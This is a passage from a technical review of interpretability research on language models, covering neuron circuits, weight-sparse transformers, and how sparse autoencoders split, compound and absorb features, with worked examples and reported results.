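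The pentagon's orientation is arbitrary in the residual stream but matters in a layer of ReLU neurons. With the directions above, feature 4 has two negative coordinates, so ReLU would erase it. ReLU therefore rules out some overlapping arrangements, but not all of them.

Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret. A later neuron that reads along $w_1$ to detect feature 1 also gets a weight of 0.31 on feature 2 and −0.81 on feature 3, whether or not those features are relevant to its function. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online interpretability articles, describes such interference weights as irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. They can link components that never interact on real text, so even an analyst who knows the features perfectly can infer a circuit from the weights that has no effect in practice.

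### Small circuits made of neurons

For some years, evidence from trained language models seemed to count against treating neurons as primitives. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only a small minority of neurons had counterparts in other models that were active on the same text. This comparison tests whether separate networks learn the same neurons, not whether repeated decompositions of one fixed network agree. Each network's neurons could still be good primitives for that network, but if most neurons do not recur, a catalogue of neurons from one model is of limited use for another.

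*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gave another reason for pessimism. Interpretable features, such as those from SAEs, were typically combinations of very many neurons, so circuits that included all those neurons would be intractably large. Superposition seemed to explain this, and SAEs were one response to it.

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, tested the claim about circuit size directly. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a benchmark on subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Each of four sentence templates had 300 pairs of singular and plural examples for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. To build a circuit, they scored every unit's contribution to the preference for the correct verb and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then fixed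 all the other units at their average values and measured how much of the preference survived:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb. If the gap is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every unit fixed at its average, and 3.8 with only the units outside the circuit fixed, faithfulness is 95%. They also fixed the units in the circuit and left the rest free, to check that little of the preference for the correct verb remained.

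With an improved scoring method, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect results on both measures. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of latents from publicly available SAEs, and they needed no extra term for what an SAE fails to reconstruct.

Much of the earlier disagreement came from confusion about what a neuron is. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, after multiplication by $W_{\text{out}}$, as their "neuron" baseline. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, and a single neuron can write to all of them. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations before that multiplication, with the same network and task, circuits became about 100 times smaller. This is good evidence that the privileged basis matters in practice.

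Ranking neurons with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients, closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents. Integrated gradients estimates a unit's effect by averaging gradients at several values between a baseline and the unit's actual value. RelP takes a single gradient through a copy of the model in which the nonlinear steps are frozen at their values for the current input. The final test still used the original model. The better ranking revealed a smaller circuit in the same model, so any reported circuit size is only an upper bound on the number of neurons needed. Earlier claims that neuron circuits had to be huge were based partly on a poor search method.

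These results restore the case for using neurons to trace a particular behaviour, but they do not show that each neuron has one meaning. Suppose that only feature 1 of the pentagon varies in a set of examples. Two coordinates then carry all the relevant information, so a circuit of two units is complete even though both are polysemantic. Templates that vary little except in grammatical number are fairly close to this case. Arora and colleagues also found small circuits when they identified them without the paired examples, but this only slightly eases the concern because the sentences came from the same templates.

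Their other experiment gives more direct evidence about meaning. They asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced 257 neurons with large contributions. They hand-picked 23 of these whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, steering a single neuron from the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Some neurons evidently have a role that a person can name. The other 234 in the Dallas circuit are harder to judge, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete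 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The connections are less sparse than the neurons. On the agreement task, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. A full account of how neurons affect one another is therefore much longer than a list of 200 neurons.

### Training for sparse weights

If polysemantic neurons result from how a network learns to fit many features into fewer neurons, a different training procedure should produce neurons that each respond to fewer unrelated features. To test this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron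 could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

This constraint gives the residual stream a privileged basis as well. Rotating the stream would preserve the function the network computes, but it would violate the constraint by making most of the zero weights nonzero. An analyst can therefore use the stream's coordinates as units without a learned dictionary. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* states the assumption behind this, which is that the neurons and residual coordinates are the features. Under that assumption, sparse weights imply sparse circuits.

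Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that kept the loss below a target when all other units were fixed at their average activation. The circuits from the constrained models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss on code.

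The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer is positive on both kinds of opening quote, and another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. An attention head ten layers later uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, counting reads from and writes to the residual stream as units. Its four central components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so an analyst might hope to understand them without first choosing a task. But when Gao and colleagues checked units from this circuit on the whole training distribution, some responded to a single thing and others did not. In circuits for harder tasks, they found concepts spread across several units that also did other work.

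Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, compared sparse and dense models without choosing a task. They set single nonzero weights in feed-forward layers to zero, one at a time, and had a language model describe the contexts where this changed the predictions. To pass, a description had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only in the contexts it described also had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%.

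| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse model's advantage is less than twofold on the original text but more than sixfold on new text, because most descriptions of the dense model's weights do not generalise. The same procedure therefore finds far more describable weights in one network than in the other, which is hard to explain if the method simply creates its units. Networks do seem to have clean units to different degrees, though around 85 to 90% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test even in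 the sparse models.

There is less reason to trust the circuits extracted from such models. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced most of the difference in circuit size, then used the pruning method to look for a circuit that performed a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time. The sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10.

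Drori also pruned a model on sentences in which a pronoun refers to the first of two people of opposite genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, presumably because they relied on the second name and predicted the opposite pronoun. The original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on these same-gender sentences. Some units responded to female names in the pruned model but to male names in the original. Sparse training determines which units exist, but the roles an analyst finds for them in a pruned circuit may be a result of the pruning.

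Drori set unwanted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages, which may be safer. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspects a similar problem in recent work on neurons, but has not checked. With enough units to choose from, the researcher argues, one can remove a set whose errors happen to cancel. This is probably less of a problem for the circuits of Arora and colleagues, who ranked neurons by estimated contribution and did not search directly for the set with the best final score.

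Dense networks seem to share some of the same computations without having such clean units. The sparse model by Gao and colleagues determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. In another experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's unit for quote type and translating the change into the dense model sharply raised the probability of the other quotation mark. The dense model therefore has a direction that works like the sparse unit. But because they trained the sparse model and the maps to match the dense model, the experiment does not show that this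 direction functions as a separate part of the dense model.

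## Feature splitting in larger sparse autoencoders

The analyst chooses how many latents an SAE has, and a larger dictionary can replace one latent from a smaller dictionary with several more specific ones. In a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary for the same layer, three latents took its place. Leask and colleagues describe them as responding to letters, to digits, and to encoded ASCII (ordinary text) within base64.

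Researchers call this feature splitting. The three latents may match distinctions that the network makes. Base64 that encodes English is more predictable than base64 that encodes an image, so a network trained to predict the next token could predict better by telling them apart. But three narrow latents could also appear merely because they lower the SAE's own training loss, and finding them in the dictionary does not show which explanation is right.

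### Why a larger dictionary favours compounds

Leask and colleagues explain the incentive with a network that represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A small SAE can learn one latent per colour and one per shape, six in all, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one.

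Suppose the network represents a blue square as $c + s$, where $c$ stands for blue and $s$ for square, and both have length one and are at right angles. Then

$$c + s = 1\cdot c + 1 \cdot s = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{c+s}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Both descriptions reconstruct the activation exactly, and the compound direction on the right also has length one. The coefficients add up to 2 for the separate latents and 1.41 for the compound, so using the compound lowers the sparsity penalty by about 30%. This holds even if colour and shape are statistically independent. A dictionary needs nine latents to hold all nine compounds, so enlarging it from six to nine makes this solution possible without any change to the network.

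A sparse autoencoder can represent every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes with 30 latents, three of them active at a time, or with 1,000 latents, one for each combination and only one active at a time. The gap between the two counts grows quickly as more properties are added.

Compound latents reconstruct activations less accurately when the strengths of their parts vary independently. For the activation $2c + s$, the best multiple of the compound direction leaves a squared error of 0.5, while the separate latents leave none. The incentive to learn compounds is therefore strongest for properties that are either present or absent.

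In this example, "blue" and "square" have each split into three narrower latents. Every latent in the larger dictionary has two parents in the smaller one, so the two dictionaries do not form the tree of general and specific concepts that the base64 example might suggest.

An SAE can also lower its loss by splitting when there are no features to combine. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues, who sampled points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so that the data had two features by construction. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the comparison holds for unlimited data. Presumably the extra latents describe random scatter within the clouds. A split alone is therefore not evidence of finer structure in the network.

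Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. On a simple sentence task, at least ten latents together represented a position attribute with only two values. The latents were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and these sets had no evident meaning.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each with twice as many latents as the one before. All eight used the same text and penalty weight. The last column below shows the average number of active latents divided by the total number of latents.

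| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Squared reconstruction error | Share of tokens on which the average latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 2.6% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.36% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.04% |

The number of active latents hardly grows after the first few doublings, so the average latent in the largest dictionary is active about a hundred times less often than one in the smallest. That could mean the larger dictionaries contain rare features the smaller ones lack, or that they split the same features into narrower ones.

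To separate these possibilities, Leask and colleagues move latents between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They copy a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. A fall in error is evidence that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, while a rise probably means that the latent duplicates something already in it. For example, if the smaller dictionary already reconstructs the part $d$ of an activation perfectly, adding a second latent for $d$ makes the output $2d$, which is off by $d$.

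There are too many combinations of latents to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sort the latents by direction. For each latent in the larger dictionary, with decoder direction $d_i$, they find the closest direction $d'_j$ in the smaller dictionary and call the latent novel if

$$\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) < \theta .$$

Otherwise, they call it a reconstruction latent. They set $\theta$ to 0.7 for GPT-2 after checking which latents lowered the error when inserted. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary are novel compared with the first. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's average error is 0.59 higher when this latent is active than when it is not, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. Inserting all the novel latents into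 the smaller dictionary lowers its error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two dictionaries.

Inserting a reconstruction latent alone tends to raise the error, so it has to replace latents from the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues link latents across the two dictionaries wherever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, then swap each linked group as a whole. In some groups, one latent in the smaller dictionary corresponds to several in the larger one, which is the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues described. In others, one latent in the larger dictionary is close to several in the smaller one. For example, a latent for "blue square" would be close to latents for "blue" and "square".

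Swaps almost always reduce the number of active latents, as expected if the larger dictionary uses more specialised latents for the same information. The main text says that swapping improves reconstruction on average, but the appendix says that it generally increases the error. Both could be true if most swaps increase the error slightly and a few reduce it a lot. Adding only the novel latents lowers the error to about 2.45. Making all the swaps as well yields the larger dictionary, with an error of 2.22, so the swaps must help overall.

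Leask and colleagues repeated the procedure on two publicly available SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,384 latents and the other with 32,768. They could again move gradually from the smaller to the larger dictionary, but the best threshold was now 0.4.

A threshold that changes this much between models is a practical cut-off, and Shi and colleagues point out that it divides a continuous range of cosines. It can also misclassify compounds. "Blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it barely counts as a reconstruction latent. A compound of three equal parts at right angles has a cosine of only 0.58 with each part, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. The count of 657 is therefore uncertain.

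The argument against completeness is stronger, because it depends on a measured drop in error, not on the label "novel". Smaller dictionaries miss information about the activations. But the test with two clouds shows that extra latents can lower the loss even when there are no more features to find, so a drop in error does not show that each novel latent is a feature missing from the smaller dictionary.

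### Taking the "Einstein" latent apart

For atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE. They took the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and treated them as if they were activations. The second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij}\, m_j .$$

Here $m_j$ is the direction of a meta-latent and $g_{ij}$ is how much of it goes into latent $i$. GPT-4o-mini described each meta-latent by summarising what all the latents it contributed to had in common.

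One of the 49,152 latents activates on mentions of Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE splits its direction into a sum of six parts, which respond to science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby splits into parts for sports activities, sports leagues, words that start with R, and references to Ireland. A latent for the Android operating system includes a part for Californian cities. Some of these parts belong in a definition of the concept, while others reflect spelling or loose association.

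Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions with a matching test. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 latents, against 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options came from random latents, so a rough description would often be enough to identify the right one. For example, "German", "scientist" and "famous" would separate a latent for Einstein from one for semicolons or cooking verbs, but not from one for Max Planck.

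The parts also resemble latents that a smaller SAE finds directly in the network's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest neighbour from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This is probably their best evidence, because one dictionary came from activations and the other from decoder directions. However, both were trained to give sparse descriptions, which may account for some of the agreement.

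The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. Four random directions could not account for nearly as much of a vector in 768 dimensions, so the latents share structure. But for a latent with an average fit, the unexplained part is still two-thirds as long as the difference between the latent's direction and the average direction. In the Einstein latent, the unexplained part might be what makes it specific to him. If so, the latent adds something new to the general properties it combines. A larger meta-SAE would probably explain more, but its latents could split too, and then someone would have to choose its size.

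Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. A latent's decoder direction alone does not determine when the latent is active. For example, a biography of Planck also concerns science, fame and Germany, but an Einstein latent should not activate on it. To show that the network composes its representation of Einstein from these parts, one would have to change a part, such as "German", and check whether the network's later behaviour changes as expected.

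The latents of a large dictionary are therefore not atomic if we treat fewer, more widely shared directions as simpler, which is a reasonable rule but one that comes from the analyst.

### Features with no natural number of parts

The colours and shapes in the example above have a fixed number of values, but many quantities do not. Even a perfect method might have no natural place to stop splitting those quantities.

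*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months around another. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so adding two days to Wednesday means turning about 103 degrees. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B apparently use these circles to do this arithmetic. Neither coordinate of a point on the circle means much alone, and any rotated pair of axes would work as well, so the natural unit would be the whole plane.

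An SAE has to cover the circle with separate directions. Since ReLU latents cannot be negative, it needs at least three. Suppose it has $n$ latents, evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, and reconstructs each point exactly from the two nearest directions. Averaged over the circle, the coefficients then add up to

$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n} .$$

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of coefficients |
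|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 16 | 1.013 |
| 32 | 1.003 |

The sum can never reach 1, so another doubling always lowers the penalty, but by less each time. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) tested this by training ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. They could lower their loss slightly by tiling the circle with more latents, each active less often. ("Manifold" is the mathematical term for a smooth shape such as a curve or surface.)

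In a real dictionary, latents that tile a circle are not available for other features. The number of latents used for the circle therefore depends on how often it occurs in the training text and on which other features compete for latents, so that number does not measure how many parts the circle has.

Weekdays may not be the best example, however, because there are only seven of them. If the network used only seven points, splitting would end at seven latents. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) investigates whether it does, using 49,678 excerpts of natural text that end in a weekday. It keeps the preceding text and replaces the last word with each of the seven days. This shows whether an activation that seems to lie between two days has moved around the circle, or whether the preceding text has shifted all seven days together.

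Shi and colleagues also question the causal evidence. GPT-2 Small has clean circles but correctly answers only 8 of 49 questions about adding days. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying the circular part of one activation into another reproduces most of the effect of copying the whole layer's activation. This shows that the circle carries enough information for the task, but not that the model computes with it. A similar circle can arise when a network compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a smaller space.

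In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of activations for a wider range of continuous quantities (age, temperature, colour and dates) in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This is better evidence than the shape alone, though an intervention can cause smooth changes even at activations that ordinary text never produces.

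They distinguish three ways an SAE could represent such a curve. It could capture the curve with a small group of latents that are all active everywhere on it and whose directions span the space it occupies. It could shatter the curve into pieces, with different latents active on each. Or it could dilute the curve across many overlapping latents, so that no small group is enough to reconstruct it. In a test with 48 artificial shapes, the outcome depended on how many latents could be active at once, a limit the analyst sets. As the researchers raised this limit, the same kind of SAE went from shattering the shapes to capturing them, and then to diluting them.

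On Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five types of SAE in two sizes and at three levels of sparsity. For each curve, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the curve these could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the SAEs were diluting their curves. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some latents that were active on years with the same final digit and others that followed the decade. Each of these latents is easy to describe but covers only part of how the model represents years.

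Bhalla and colleagues also compared ways of finding latents that belong to the same curve. Grouping latents by which ones are active together separated colours, days and temperatures, but grouping them by the similarity of their decoder directions did not. This is another reason to be careful with stitching, which relies on decoder directions to identify latents with the same function.

Bhalla and colleagues note that an SAE must preserve the geometry of activations to reconstruct them well. Fragmentation therefore does not mean that information is lost, but it does undermine the practice of treating each latent on its own as a primitive.

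Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore propose a larger unit. Their block-sparse featurizer groups directions into blocks and selects whole blocks:

$$x \approx \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g .$$

$D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, $z_g$ contains $b$ coordinates, and $S$ is the small set of active blocks. The simplest versions keep the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. Rotating the axes inside a block does not change that length, so the method selects a plane or a larger subspace without favouring any direction in it. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a whole colour circle, which can switch on as one unit.

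Fel and colleagues applied this to InceptionV1, an image classifier with a well-known family of neurons that detect curves at different orientations. Each neuron or SAE latent covers a slice of the full 360 degrees, but a single block stayed active across all orientations and reconstructed them as one connected shape. Fel and colleagues conclude that the many SAE latents are an artifact of the method.

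That seems right for the exact number of latents. But the network's own curve-detecting neurons also divide orientation into slices. An SAE may exaggerate a division that the network already makes, so the success of one block does not show that the slices are unreal.

The analyst also has to choose the block size $b$, and reconstruction always improves as $b$ grows. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix, a one-dimensional curve that needs a block of three coordinates. Fel and colleagues choose $b$ by counting the bits needed to describe an activation at a fixed accuracy. Picking one block out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, whereas picking three single directions out of 3,000 takes about 32. Larger blocks therefore save bits on selection but need more coordinates. For the vision model DINOv3,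 descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions occupied only about three on average.

This is encouraging, because the data limited the size of the blocks even when the researchers allowed much larger ones. But the best block size also fell somewhat as the number of blocks grew, so dictionary size still matters. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few low-dimensional shapes, which Fel and colleagues present as a hypothesis. Blocks work well when the hypothesis is true. On artificial data built this way, they recovered 93 to 97% of each shape's variance, while the best-matching units of an ordinary SAE recovered only about 53%.

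### Levels, nested dictionaries and the choice of width

Someone who thinks SAEs find features can reply that coarse and fine latents are both real. A network might represent base64 in general as well as digits within base64, just as a person knows both "dog" and "greyhound". Dictionaries of different sizes would then show different levels of one hierarchy. On this view, SAEs still find features, but we can no longer hope that one dictionary of the right size would list them all.

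The reply needs evidence that the network uses both levels. If "digits in base64" and "letters in base64" had different effects on later layers, the split would reflect something the network does. Shi and colleagues looked for a study that separates the roles of split latents this way in GPT-2 but found none. Compounds also fit poorly into a hierarchy, since "blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", and the larger dictionary may have no latent for either.

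Narrower latents also do not always detect narrower concepts reliably. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write text similar to examples that activated a latent, then checked how often the new text activated it. In one SAE with about a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 latents with the most interpretable examples were active on half or fewer of the new texts. Human raters compared the new texts that failed to activate a latent with its usual examples and judged 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for real examples.

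Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven SAE variants. Some of this decline is due to absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare latents and those that did not respond to shortened examples, which removed 79% of latents in the largest dictionaries, so the trend is based on an increasingly selective sample. Most of the latents they kept in the million-latent SAE still scored well. Many fine-grained latents may mark real distinctions, but a latent with a clear description can miss some instances of its concept.

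Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to learn several levels at once. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the analyst sets a series of increasing sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, and so do the first $m_2$, and so on. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstruction for each size as a partial sum, which in the notation used here is

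$$\hat{x}^{(m_i)} = b + \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j(x)\, d_j .$$

Training penalises the error of every partial sum.

This can remove the incentive to form compounds. In the example of colours and shapes, with 15 latents and nested sizes of 6 and 15, the first six latents have to represent all nine combinations on their own. Three colours and three shapes do this perfectly, while six compounds would leave three combinations without a latent of their own. The full reconstruction includes the same six contributions, so it is already exact, and adding a latent for "blue square" would count the square twice. But if the analyst had set the first size to 9, nine compounds would have represented the combinations just as well.

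The published design can avoid fixed levels by drawing the sizes at random for each training batch, but it still forces the latents into an order from general to specific. Shi and colleagues note that the nesting supplies a hierarchy in advance and does not establish that the model uses one.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to do best or nearly best at detecting known concepts and removing them selectively, and that their performance holds up or improves in larger dictionaries. However, they do not guarantee the same useful latents in every training run or at every level of sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues found that five types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, diluted curved features on average. Matryoshka SAEs are still meant to find features, and they make broad latents more useful, but the analyst partly chooses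 the levels they produce.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. No size was best in all their tests. When they used a single latent to detect a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied across eight datasets. Larger dictionaries were generally worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though not every increase in size made the results worse.

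An analyst who chooses a sparse autoencoder's width for its usefulness gives up the claim that its latents are the network's features. The choice is still sensible for building a detector or steering a model, because neither requires the latents to be unique or atomic. But if one latent for base64 suits one project and three suit another, the analyst has learned only which description is convenient for each project and cannot conclude from that how many features the network has.

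## Feature absorption in the first-letter task

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) investigates why latents with clear descriptions fail to activate on some inputs that fit those descriptions. It uses the task of identifying a word's first letter, where anyone can check the answer.

The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 2B and the SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for that model. Each prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with a new word whose first letter the model has to name. Gemma does this well, so its activation at the new word's position probably encodes the letter.

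Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. The probe's weights form a direction, and for each letter they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to it.

No SAE's letter latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents per word, these latents were usually right when active but missed many words that start with their letter. In SAEs with many active latents per word, they missed fewer of these words but were also active on words that start with other letters.

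### The "starts with S" latent and the word "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.81. It activates on most S-words that the probe recognises, but not on "short". Latent 1085 activates instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

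The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time and measured the change in the gap between the correct letter's score and the average score of the other letters. For "short", removing latent 1085 lowered this gap by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. In a second test, removing all of latent 1085 except the part along the probe direction had no significant effect. Since the cosine is 0.12, that remaining part makes up about 1.4% of the latent direction's squared length, yet it accounts for almost all of the latent's influence on the answer.

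In feature absorption, a general latent is inactive on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent already includes its direction.

### Why sparsity produces exceptions

Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for whatever is specific to "short". Both have length one and they are at right angles. Since "short" starts with S, $c$ is present only when $p$ is. Suppose that the activation is $p$ on four-fifths of S-words and $p + c$ on the remaining fifth. (The word "short" is much rarer than that, but the argument is the same.)

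| Dictionary | Active latents on $p$ | Active latents on $p + c$ | Mean L0 | Where the first latent is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p,\ c\}$ | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | All S-words |
| $\{p,\ p+c\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | S-words other than "short" |

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every activation exactly. The mean L0 is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the second scores better under a method that rewards sparsity. The first latent has the same decoder direction in both dictionaries, but it fires on all S-words in the first and only 80% of them in the second.

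The encoder produces the exception by reading along $p - c$ instead of $p$:

$$(p - c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0 .$$

An analyst who looks only at decoder directions would therefore find a perfect "starts with S" latent and miss the exception. Leask and colleagues' stitching experiments compare latents by decoder direction, so they could not distinguish the two versions of this latent.

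Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that penalise the sum of activations. They let absorption vary by degrees, from $\delta = 0$ (none) to $\delta = 1$ (complete). On $p + c$, the general latent has activation $1 - \delta$, and the specific latent has the direction $c + \delta p$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. If a share $q$ of S-words are specific cases, the average penalty is proportional to

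$$q\,(2 - \delta) + (1 - q),$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ grows. Their proof lets the direction $c + \delta p$ become longer than one. If the analyst holds it at length one, the saving on a specific case is smaller, the same as for the "blue square" compound, but complete absorption is still the cheapest option.

They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the pattern in the table's second row for those two, while the other two each kept their own latent. When the general feature varied in strength, absorption was sometimes partial, and the feature's latent stayed weakly active, at 0.22 instead of 1. Milder absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general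 one 5% of the time. Training also favours absorption in SAEs that fix the number of active latents instead of penalising them, because a latent that isn't needed for one part of the activation can be used to reconstruct another.

Feature splitting is easier to work with than absorption because an analyst can find the separate latents and use them together. In one Gemma Scope SAE, for example, the letter L has one latent for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. After absorption, the general latent still looks general, but it has exceptions that its most strongly activating examples do not show.

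### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues first find the latents that together detect a letter, adding one only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps them from counting splits such as the two L latents as absorption. They then take the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents, and estimate how much every other latent affects the model's answer. A word counts as absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

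Passing the cosine threshold is weak evidence of absorption on its own. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so roughly one random direction in nine would pass. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold only to filter out obvious non-candidates before the compute-intensive step, and they identify absorption mainly by requiring a large, dominant effect.

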